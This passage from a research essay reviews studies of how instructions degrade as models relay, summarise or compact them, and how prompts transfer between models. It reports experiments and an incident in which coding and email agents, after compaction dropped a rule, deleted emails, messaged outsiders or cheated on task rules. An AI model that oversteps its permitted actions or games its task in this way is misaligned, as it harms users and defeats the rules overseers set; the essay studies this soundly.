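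The order of the hosts matters in only one of the two calculations. Under independent loss, one weak host does the same damage at hop 1 as at hop 10. With attractors, later hosts have more influence. For example, a text that starts at B's attractor and goes through nine hops of B and one of A ends with a firmness of 0.68 if A comes first and 0.50 if A comes last.

Iterated learning leads to the same equation. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that all participants share a prior, so it doesn't directly cover a mixed chain. Consider hosts that estimate how often something happens from *n* observations, where each host's prior has a mean *m* and carries as much weight as *k* extra observations. If the previous host's estimate was *x*, the next estimate will on average be

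(*km* + *nx*)/(*k* + *n*) = *m* + [*n*/(*k* + *n*)](*x* − *m*).

This is again a straight line, with its attractor at the prior mean and a slope that falls as the prior gets stronger. With ten observations per hop, A's slope of 0.5 corresponds to a prior with the weight of ten observations, and B's slope of 0.9 to a prior with the weight of about one. The mixed chain settles much closer to A's prior mean than to B's, because A gives less weight to its input.

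Mixing models makes little difference to drift when the models have the same expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which chains of people learned a mathematical function and passed it on. The chains converged on positive linear functions within one to four generations, whatever function they started with, evidently because the participants expected much the same kind of relationship. Language models trained on overlapping corpora may also share many expectations.

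The straight-line model rules out results beyond the two attractors, but other models of drift allow them. Suppose the archive's rule can say that the owner must agree to a deletion, that the owner must be told, or that the agent may delete freely. At each hop, model A has a 10% chance of confusing "must agree" with "must be told", in either direction, and never changes "may delete freely". Model B has a 10% chance of confusing "must be told" with "may delete freely", in either direction, and never changes "must agree". If the archive starts with "must agree", neither model alone can reach "may delete freely". If they take turns, starting with A, the chance that the rule says "may delete freely" is 9% after ten hops and approaches one in three in a very long chain. Each model alone has two closed sets of texts, which a chain can't leave once it enters, but the alternating chain has only one.

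### Mistral and Llama in one chain

In an appendix to their telephone-game study, Perez and colleagues compared chains of Mistral 7B, chains of Llama 3 8B, and chains that combined the two, with either model going first. They used the same four properties and three tasks as in the main study, so the two mixed conditions yielded 24 attractor estimates. The mixed attractor often lay between those of the two single-model chains, as the straight-line model predicts, but not always, and they do not count the exceptions.

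Some exceptions would occur even if the model were exactly right. In the main experiment, the estimated toxicity attractors of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were within about 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise alone could push the mixed chain's estimate outside such a narrow gap. If the true attractors were identical and the three estimates had independent errors of the same size, the mixed estimate would fall between the other two only a third of the time, since each of the three would be equally likely to be in the middle. Positivity is a fairer test because Llama's attractor was probably between 0.15 and 0.64 lower than Mistral's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

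The way the attractor is calculated also magnifies errors. A fitted line passes through the average starting value, *x̄*, and the average final value, *ȳ*, so we can write the attractor position as

*x*\* = *x̄* + (*ȳ* − *x̄*)/(1 − *s*).

If average positivity rises from 0.1 to 0.2 over the chain, a slope of 0.7 puts the attractor at 0.43, while a slope of 0.8 puts it at 0.60. Small errors in the slope change the estimated attractor most when the slope is near 1, where the pull is weak. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable for rephrasing.

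Other exceptions could be real effects of mixing. A host might overcorrect, making firm texts gentle and gentle texts firm. Its slope would then be negative, and so would one of the weights in the formula. If B had a slope of −0.5 instead of 0.9, firmness would settle at 0.92 after each of B's hops, above both attractors.

Properties of a text can also affect one another. Suppose one model splits long sentences and another adds a caveat to every sentence. Splitting creates more sentences to attach caveats to, so together the models could produce more caveats than either would alone, and an instruction might get buried in them.

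A third possibility is that an occasional hop through Mistral pushes a text from one of the two positivity clusters in Llama's chains into the other. The average for the mixed chains could then move a long way, even if Mistral changed each text only a little.

The order of the models should have mattered little in this experiment. For example, an attractor strength of 0.6 over 50 hops corresponds to a slope of 0.4 for the whole chain but about 0.98 for a single hop. If both models had that single-hop slope and their attractors were at 0.2 and 0.8, an alternating chain would move back and forth by only about 0.006. A large difference between chains starting with Mistral and chains starting with Llama would therefore suggest noise, or an effect that the straight-line fit doesn't capture.

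### Relays through French and Thai

Tone and length can stay about the same while the facts change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) checked whether the facts changed. For mixed chains, they mainly used 150 BBC news texts from 2024, each 100 to 200 words long. Models translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times. Each round trip takes two hops, so these chains were 200 hops long.

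Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each text by splitting it into small factual claims and checking each one against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports. It falls when a host changes or invents a fact, but simply omitting one doesn't necessarily lower it. An archive instruction that lost its deadline could still score perfectly, so the score measures distortion more than omission.

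The team first ran single-model chains of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B through six languages. French was among the least damaging languages, and Thai was the most damaging. In one of Llama's Thai chains, the original story said that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips, the story said that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, the fine had become $50,000 in compensation paid to the bus, and after 100 the same sum had gone to a small car.

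For the mixed chains, Mohamed and colleagues picked one of the two models at random for each translation. On average, Llama handled both directions in a quarter of the round trips, Mistral handled both in another quarter, and each handled one direction in the rest. The team expected mixing to add distortion. The table shows the average fall in the score per round trip, with standard errors in brackets.

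| Chain | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.004 (0.003) | 0.018 (0.009) |
| Mistral alone | 0.007 (0.004) | 0.038 (0.022) |
| Llama and Mistral mixed | 0.007 (0.004) | 0.035 (0.019) |

In French, the mixed chain lost facts faster than Llama alone. Mohamed and colleagues describe it as slightly worse than both models, but its rate matches Mistral's to three decimal places. They also report that mixing lowered their wording and similarity scores in French. In Thai, the mixed chain's rate was about 85% of the way from Llama's to Mistral's.

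The Thai result seems to come from one weak model in the chain, Mistral. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that Mistral saw less Thai in training than Llama did. If so, Mistral would translate the text poorly each time it was randomly picked, and Llama could not recover the facts that Mistral had changed. But the mixed chain and Mistral alone differ by only 0.003, with standard errors of about 0.02. The French differences are also no bigger than their standard errors. The data are consistent with this explanation but rule out few others.

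The rates are also more reliable as a ranking than as measures of how fast the score falls. The score starts at 1 and cannot go below 0, so the average drop per round trip, taken over all 100, could not exceed 0.01. Several published rates are higher, so they must be some other kind of average.

Mohamed and colleagues then tested longer round trips, in which Llama and Mistral translated a text through both French and Thai, in random order, before returning it to English. The factual score fell to 0.063 after ten round trips and 0.04 after 100. With German and Chinese added, the score was 0.054 after ten round trips and again ended at 0.04. The extra translations could explain the difference after ten round trips even if the variety of languages had no effect, because a round trip through four languages needs five translations instead of three.

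Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, had the opposite effect on the French and Thai route. The score after ten round trips was 0.075 with Gemma and 0.063 without it, and the average rate of loss was slightly lower, at 0.034 instead of 0.036. The advantage had vanished by the hundredth round trip. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that Gemma helped because it has one to two billion more parameters than the other two models.

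None of these longer routes was also run with a single model, so the results don't show whether Llama and Mistral together did worse than either would have alone. They do show that adding one particular model helped a little for a while.

### Why rephrasing went differently

In a smaller test, Mohamed and colleagues asked the same models to rephrase 30 of the news texts 100 times while preserving their full meaning. Llama alone stayed closest to the original wording and meaning, followed by Mistral alone. Llama and Mistral together drifted further than either alone, and Llama, Mistral and Gemma together drifted furthest. The ranking was the same for the factual scores, though these fell more steadily.

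In the English-only task, which is closer to an ordinary handoff, mixing Llama and Mistral produced a worse outcome than either model alone. For someone relaying instructions, this is the most worrying result in the study. The presence of a weaker model cannot explain it, because if losses were independent, the weaker model alone should do at least as badly on any given element. The two models could instead have complementary weaknesses, with Mistral blurring facts that Llama handles well, and vice versa.

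Another explanation is that switching models keeps the text from settling into a stable pattern. Wang and colleagues' single-model chains tended to preserve meaning better when they fell into regular two-step cycles. A second model may break such a cycle. If one model alternates between "begin" and "start", the other may change "start" to "launch", giving the first a new word to replace, and each extra change could alter a fact. Similarly, in the straight-line calculation, a single-model chain stops moving at its attractor, while an alternating chain keeps moving back and forth.

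It is too early to need to choose between these explanations, and the result itself is tentative. The sample was only thirty texts. Each model also ran with its own default decoding settings, and the team found in a separate test that more random sampling increases the damage, so some of the difference between hosts may come from their settings. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have between seven and nine billion parameters. If stronger hosts lose almost nothing when they pass text on, mixing them would have less loss to increase.

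A model's value in a chain also depends on the task, since Gemma slowed the loss in translation but was part of the worst combination in rephrasing. If Gemma's size explained why it helped with translation, we would expect it to help with rephrasing too. Gemma may be better at Thai but paraphrase more loosely. Testing each model on the actual relay task would help to check this.

### Newer models, repetition and conversation

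Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash take turns rephrasing the first sentences of book summaries for 50 hops. Some sentences still recurred word for word, so alternating models does not always prevent the repetition seen in single-model chains. Some phrasings seem stable enough that a text can move away from them, pass through another company's model and then return to them.

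No hop can add evidence about the original text, whichever model performs it. A strong model that follows a weak one can write a clearer instruction, and may even guess a missing rule correctly, but its only evidence of that rule is what the weak model passed on.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect to changing the model. When Geng and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini but alternated two rephrasing prompts, the chains produced more distinct sentences than with one fixed prompt, though some sentences still recurred. These counts again cover only exact wording. In a real pipeline, the hosts usually have different prompts as well as different training, so if drift gets worse after a handoff between vendors, the prompts are as plausible a cause as the models.

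*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined meaning in free conversation rather than in a relay. Three models talked for 200 rounds without a set topic or task, and each could draw on earlier parts of the conversation. The mixed groups combined GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, while the comparison groups used three copies of one model. There were three runs for each type of group.

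The team divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and computed an embedding for each block. They used cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to measure how far a conversation had moved from its opening block. They also measured how far apart separate conversations were at the same stage. After correction for multiple comparisons, mixing models did not reliably increase either distance. With only three runs per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

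Kong and colleagues call the lack of movement "semantic collapse" because they wanted to know whether groups of models can keep exploring new ideas. For a relayed goal, staying close to the starting point would usually be desirable. All the conversations also began from the same topic-free setup, so their similarity does not show that models erase differences between starting texts, as a strong attractor would. The participants could consult earlier messages, which a host in a chain cannot do. In this experiment, putting three differently trained models together did not move a long conversation noticeably further from where it began.

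In the same study, Kong and colleagues compared the early and late parts of conversations along several scales of meaning. The results may indicate which changes might add up in a mixed chain and which might cancel out. All four models moved from making statements toward asking questions. On a scale from individualism to collectivism, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved toward individualism. GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached in tone, and the other three became warmer.

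It is uncertain whether relayed instructions behave similarly. If they do, switching between these models would not stop a firm order from turning into a question, because all of them tend to make that change. Their opposite effects on tone might partly cancel, leaving the text closer to that of whichever model has the stronger effect.

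## Which parts of an instruction are lost and which grow stronger?

Rewriting usually keeps what an instruction asks for but loses the limits on how to do it. Much of the evidence comes from agents that summarise their own work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software has a model write a summary, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. This creates a chain because each stretch of work starts from a summary of what came before. The model usually has to summarise a long working record with the instruction somewhere inside it, which is harder than passing on three sentences.

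### The aim and the prohibitions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated, and a judge model checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, they dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family, so the exact rates depend on the judge.

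Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, such as what to build, and drops what it can continue without, such as a rule that a folder is off limits. The loss is then hard to notice because the agent's files show what it is building but not what the user ruled out.

The losses grow over repeated summaries. In another of their tests, agents had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents were prompted to include constraints that should persist. The loss slows, perhaps because the average covers very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents also began cheating before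 their first summary, which may have made them less likely to restate the rules.

Constraints can survive one round of summarising mostly intact but be lost in later rounds. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in a long conversation and summarised it repeatedly. After one round, 91% of the constraints were correct and the rest were partly correct. After two rounds 62% were correct, and after three 46% were. The lost constraints included a client's veto of a particular database and the region where privacy law required the software to run. The model used default choices instead, without indicating that anything was missing.

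In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule much like the archive's, in response to an incident in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly deleted email belonging to Meta's AI alignment director, who had told it to confirm before acting. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, 28 of which ended in deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept it.

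In at least one session, the summary also made the aim stronger. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. This may partly explain why 13 sessions still had deletions when the rule was repeated after compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same link between missing rules and forbidden actions across seven models. No model broke a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, while the rule was still in view. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. Chen had three judge models re-examine 81 of the runs with compaction. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it survived the summary, but they broke it in 40% of the other 63.

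Violations appear to come from leaving limits out of a summary rather than from shortening the instructions. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed their limits when a summary kept them, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out. The researchers made these omissions deliberately, so the rate should be lower with ordinary summaries.

### Why some prohibitions last longer

Estimates of how often a prohibition survives vary widely. In the coding sessions, 63% of the instructions about what to leave alone survived one summary. Wang and colleagues placed one of 15 constraints in a record of about 100,000 tokens, usually at the start, and the summarisers kept the constraint only 17% of the time on average. Many of these records were stitched together from separate conversations, and most of the summarising models were fairly small. But the artificial records can't be the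 whole explanation, because no summariser kept more than 28.6% when the team used 126 constraints from real software projects.

In one setting, retention of the constraint was around 90% for records of 10,000 tokens and fell as the records grew. This suggests that a prohibition is more likely to be retained in a short handoff, which contains much less other text. Most summarisers also retained the constraint better when it came near the end of the record or began with a phrase marking it as important. With one of them, that phrase raised retention from 9% to 22%.

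The kind of rule matters too. Wang and colleagues found that rules about how to reach an answer or action were the most fragile. Preferences between equally good options tended to do best, but their best result was only 36%. "Ask the owner first" is partly a rule about how to reach an action, so it may be fragile too.

A model depends less on the text of a rule it would follow anyway. Chen compared rules that only make sense within one organisation, such as a spending limit, with safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules and by 6 for the safety norms. The agents often refused to break the safety norms even when nobody had stated them, so the smaller increase doesn't show that summaries preserve those norms better. Deleting an old file is normally helpful, so training probably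 does little to support the archive's prohibition.

### Exceptions and conditions

None of these experiments counted exceptions separately, so claims about what happens to them are mostly inference. Losing an exception makes an instruction stricter. If a host shortens "Report by Friday unless the owner is away" to "Report by Friday", the deadline becomes absolute. If it shortens "Never delete a file without asking its owner" to "Never delete a file", the prohibition becomes absolute too.

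The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri and Ferrara, who relayed a balanced discussion of data privacy through 100 hops of one model. The original text presented three points of view and acknowledged that every approach involved trade-offs. By the end, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. A model that has to pass on "the important parts" seems to treat competing considerations as less important. I expect exceptions in an instruction to be vulnerable for the same reason, but a discussion of privacy is very different from a deadline.

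### Numbers, names and larger documents

When the same team relayed a news story, the money figure and the quantities usually lasted, while 35% of the dates and 30% of the vote counts remained after 100 hops. Fewer than a quarter of the percentages, durations and quotations remained, and half of them were typically lost within one to three hops. These figures come from a single story, and the place name that always survived was the city the story was about, so survival may depend more on an item's role in the story than on its type. A date such as "by Friday" might therefore fare differently in an instruction, where the reader must act on it.

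*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well 19 models edit larger texts, rather than summarise them, using real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, for example by splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files again. Each call started afresh from the documents left by the previous call, so this was a single-model chain. A perfect model would have restored the original after every pair of edits.

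After 20 hops, the three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged about 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Software compared the parts of each document, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, so harmless changes in wording did not count as damage.

Python code survived best, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. In each of the other 51 fields, most models failed to do this. Models preserved natural prose, such as recipes and fiction, less well than code, and documents with a varied vocabulary less well than repetitive, highly structured ones. Instructions are prose, but they are also short, which helps. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents with about 1,000 tokens and 60% at 10,000. The models also had to edit the documents, which is more demanding than passing on a message, so these rates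 probably overstate the loss in a simple relay.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but got it wrong. For the archive, a stronger model could therefore mean a wrong deadline instead of a missing one. A later host can detect a missing deadline and request it, but it can't tell from "by Monday" alone that the original deadline was Friday.

The damage also came in bursts. About 80% of it came from round trips that lost at least ten points out of 100, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains had no such loss in 20 hops. This doesn't fit well with a simple model in which each element survives independently. In this experiment, many elements tended to go wrong together, so a chain with average damage may be fairly unusual.

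### Hedges that turn into facts

An instruction often contains claims about the world as well as orders, and some of those claims are tentative. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of such claims. If *c*(*x*) is the certainty that text *x* expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. A judge model, gpt-5.4-mini, compared the two texts directly on a five-point scale instead of scoring each separately, and it was not told which was the original. It made each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the judge reversed its answer.

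As a check on the judge, 129 people rated 240 pairs. They often disagreed with each other, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, while a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for readers in general, but many individual readers would not notice some of the shifts it counts.

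Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. They paraphrased sentences of both kinds, turned the scientific ones into news and simplified the medical ones for patients. Half of the medical sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

| Model | Scientific paraphrase | Medical paraphrase | Average of all four tasks |
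|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 24.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.3 | 49.4 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama, which raised and lowered it about equally often in scientific sentences. In medical sentences, gpt-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often. Random sampling doesn't explain the shifts, since greedy decoding produced even more of them. Larger models didn't solve the problem. In medical paraphrasing, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the sentences, hardly fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5.

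Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output, for five passes in total, and compared every version with the original. With scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first pass. With medical sentences, shifts toward greater certainty accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one pass and 40% after five, while the share of downward shifts stayed roughly level for all the models. The medical sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, so they may have had more left to remove. Each chain used only one model, and a mixed chain could accumulate shifts faster or slower.

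This may be compatible with Ghafouri and Ferrara's finding that cautious and overconfident texts both moved toward moderate certainty, because Belem and colleagues also saw movement from both ends. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered that of 20 to 50% of the most certain. If these models have an attractor for certainty, it may lie above the middle of the range that those sentences covered. Comparing the two teams' numbers can't easily test this, because the teams used different models, prompts and scales.

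### Orders and tone

Certainty is different from obligation, although English uses some of the same words for both. In "the file may be a duplicate", "may" expresses doubt, and in "the agent may delete the file", it gives permission. If a model changes "may be" to "is" in the first sentence, we can't infer from that how it would rewrite the second.

Obligations may weaken when instructions are passed on. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that AI-written text uses fewer positive words of obligation, such as "must" and "have to", than text by contemporary human writers. This suggests that some of the "musts" will disappear if hosts rewrite instructions the way they normally write, but the comparison did not involve rewriting. Sun and colleagues did measure such weakening at a handoff, using office tasks they designed.

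When one model weakens the verb in an instruction, the next can mistake a requirement for a suggestion. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) replaced words such as "must" with "recommend", "suggest" or "consider" and asked models, including GPT-4o, whether the sentence expressed an obligation. The models said yes much less often after the change, even when the situation clearly involved a duty. One model might regard "we recommend asking the owner" as a polite version of the rule, while the next reads it as optional.

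Neutral text can instead become more directive. In the privacy discussion, which recommended nothing, language such as "ensure", "prioritize" and "it is important to" rose from 1.13 to 3.08 per 100 words over the chain, though the text still took little position on the issue itself. Descriptions may therefore start to sound like instructions while strict instructions soften into advice, as we would expect if firmness had an attractor. Nobody has yet tested this by running both kinds of text through the same chain.

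Ghafouri and Ferrara found that relaying text muted its emotional intensity, especially that of morally charged negative emotions such as outrage. A rule that relies on capital letters and an angry tone might therefore lose much of its emphasis while keeping its content.

### Threats and harmful content

Negative content sometimes survives retelling. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories from earlier studies of human memory and retelling. In five experiments, ChatGPT, like the people in those studies, was more likely to retain material that was negative, threatening or social, that fitted gender stereotypes, or that described something biologically strange. The experiments used an early version of ChatGPT, and later versions have had much more training on how to behave.

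Toxicity scores fell to almost nothing in the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, but the two results are compatible. A story about a dangerous animal can contain a threat without any abuse, so a model can keep the danger and clean up the language. For the archive, this suggests that "owners have lost years of work to careless deletions" might survive better than a bare prohibition. This is only a guess for now, but it would be easy to test.

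### The archive instruction after several hops

Suppose the archive's instruction also includes the tentative claim, "Files from before 2010 may be duplicates." The table lists the most likely change to each part and the basis for expecting it. No one has tested the archive instruction itself, so "measured" means that an experiment found this kind of change in similar material.

| Part of the instruction | Likely change | Basis |
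|---|---|---|
| Keep the archive index complete | Holds, sometimes in a more active form | Measured in coding sessions; the more active form appeared in an email task |
| Never delete a file without asking its owner | Disappears or becomes advice | Measured in coding, email and office tasks |
| By Friday | Disappears or becomes another day | Loss of dates measured in one news story; the wrong day inferred from document editing |
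| Unless the owner is away | Disappears, making the deadline absolute | Inferred |
| May be duplicates | Becomes "are duplicates" | Measured in scientific and medical sentences |

After a few hops, the archive could end up with this:

> Keep the archive index complete. Files from before 2010 are duplicates. Report by Friday.

This instruction is clear and sensible, and it gives an agent a good reason to delete every file from before 2010. One host dropped a prohibition, another dropped an exception, and a third turned a guess into a fact, but none had to invent a new goal or disobey an old one. The experiments measured these changes separately, so it is unknown whether they tend to happen together.

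### When the order of the hosts matters

Because models differ so much, it matters which one writes the summary. Chen tested this with five rules specific to an organisation, having one model summarise a record and another act on the summary. When the two models differ, they form a very short mixed chain. Each figure below is the share of 15 runs in which the acting model broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
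|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend more on the summariser than on the agent, but the agent matters too. Given summaries by DeepSeek, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

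The agent broke the rule in 8 of 15 runs when DeepSeek summarised and GLM acted, but in only 2 when GLM summarised and DeepSeek acted. This difference is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a weak host did the same damage at any hop because every host rewrote the text. In a real pipeline, the last model may act without summarising. A model that drops rules from its summaries but obeys the rules it sees will do the least harm in that position.

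A short test may lead to choosing the wrong model for the other positions. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1 after two hops of editing. After 20 hops, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi to 64.1.

The last model to rewrite a text probably has the most influence on how certain it sounds. When rewriting medical sentences, Llama 3.3 70B more often lowered certainty, while the other four models more often raised it. A text that passes from Claude to Llama should therefore end up more cautious than one that passes from Llama to Claude, but Llama might put the hedges back in the wrong places.

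## Does the same text move different models to the same behaviour?

A new model may act differently on an instruction even when the text is exactly the same. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* advises developers who switch to GPT-6.2 Astra to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because Astra tends to write more concisely by default. An instruction that kept a wordy model's answers to the right length could make a more concise model leave things out. Likewise, the archive's prohibition has less effect on a model that would have asked the owner anyway.

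Most experiments in this section give the same text to several models and measure how each one behaves. Only one experiment runs a chain, and it uses the same model at every step.

### How to measure transfer

A text transfers if it has the same effect on a second model as on the model for which someone wrote it. Comparing the two models' scores isn't enough, because the second model may simply be better or worse at the task. The fairer test is to take a prompt made for model A, run it on model B, and compare it with a prompt made for B. Let *S*(*p*) be B's score with prompt *p*. If *p*₀ is a plain starting prompt and *pA* and *pB* are the prompts made for A and B, the share of the possible gain that survives the move is

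[*S*(*pA*) − *S*(*p*₀)]/[*S*(*pB*) − *S*(*p*₀)].

In a hypothetical example, B asks the owner before deleting in 60% of trials with the plain prompt, 72% with A's prompt and 78% with its own. A's prompt gives a gain of 12 points and B's own gives 18, so the share is two-thirds. A negative share would mean that B does worse with A's prompt than with the plain one.

Many studies report only the numerator of this fraction. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes a system that learned to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a bracket-matching task. Its prompts also raised the success rate of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80%. Flash reached 91%, so Pro might have gained much more from prompts learned for it, but the comparison doesn't include any.

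### Prompts for ordinary tasks

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tests whether system prompts found using one model also work on others. The researchers searched for sets of prompts that lead a model to give more varied and original answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, sets found using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced 64 to 67% of the diversity gain and 79 to 83% of the novelty gain that the model's own set produced. Qwen3-1.7B's set also improved all six measures of diversity and novelty on two much larger Qwen models. These results come from one dataset and one search per source model.

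A prompt selected for one model can also make another perform worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best chess-puzzle prompt for each of seven models and tested it on seven others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt selected for Jev 1.13 helped all seven of the other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, which gained 3.1 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The researchers selected each prompt by its best single run on the test puzzles, so some prompts may have won partly by luck. Luck could explain why a gain failed to transfer, but it explains losses on five models less convincingly.

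Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *PromptBridge* that such losses are common and severe when developers switch models. They also introduce a method for adapting prompts to a new model, and the case for that method depends on the losses being large. By contrast, Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes preferred similar prompts for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The preferences were consistent enough that a small model could choose prompts for a large one.

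The two findings may differ because prompts can vary in more than one way. If one prompt is clear and another confusing, most models should do better with the clear one. But if the prompts contain the same examples in a different order, their meaning gives no reason to prefer either. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 study of this case by Lu and colleagues. The rankings of different orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a prompt's advantage can be highly specific to one model.

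Amazon's experience with a large labelling task fits this explanation. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that "semantic directives", which tell a model what to do in terms of meaning, transferred reliably across model families, while provider-specific formatting and rules that enforce a fixed output structure needed adapting. Providers also differ in the markup they put around messages and in how their models treat a system message, so two models sent the same text by a pipeline may not receive quite the same input.

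Shortening a prompt can make its effect depend more on which model reads it. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut the examples in a prompt down to what one model needed, then ran the shortened prompt on five others. It usually still worked, but under one decoding setting, the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. A shortened prompt can leave out whatever the first model would do by default, but another model's defaults may differ. A summary that works for the model that wrote it could therefore fail, unedited, after a switch to another vendor's model.

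*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) provides the closest evidence for an agent that changes models. It measured how often three models still complied after coming under pressure. Gemma complied in 97.1% of cases, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. GLM failed to comply about twice as often as Gemma (6.2% against 2.9%), although their compliance rates differed by only 3.3 points. For a rule such as the archive's prohibition, the number of failures matters more than the overall score.

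The effect of the switch also depended on its direction. Gemma responded most to the state the agent carried over, and after a move to Gemma the agent's behaviour stayed closer to the previous model's. GLM barely responded to that state, and after a move to GLM the behaviour was closer to GLM's own default. This evidence suggests that moving an agent from one model to another tests something different from moving it back.

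### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can respond alike to a whole text and still depend on different sentences in it. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using yes-or-no reading questions and eleven models from four families. They measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how far each removal shifted the answer.

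The median *r*² between models, the share of the variation in one model's figures that a straight line can predict from another's, was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Much of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, *r*² was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within groups of questions that had the same correct answer. The difference between the two medians therefore exaggerates how much more models agree on answers than on the effects of removing sentences. Still, 0.45 is low for predicting how one model will react to an omission from how another did.

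For example, suppose the archive's instruction prohibits deleting the files and adds that they are the only copies. One model might refrain from deleting them because of the prohibition, and another because it read that they are the only copies. Both models would behave the same way in a test with the full text. But if an earlier host dropped the prohibition, only the second would still refrain.

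### Why jailbreaks transfer

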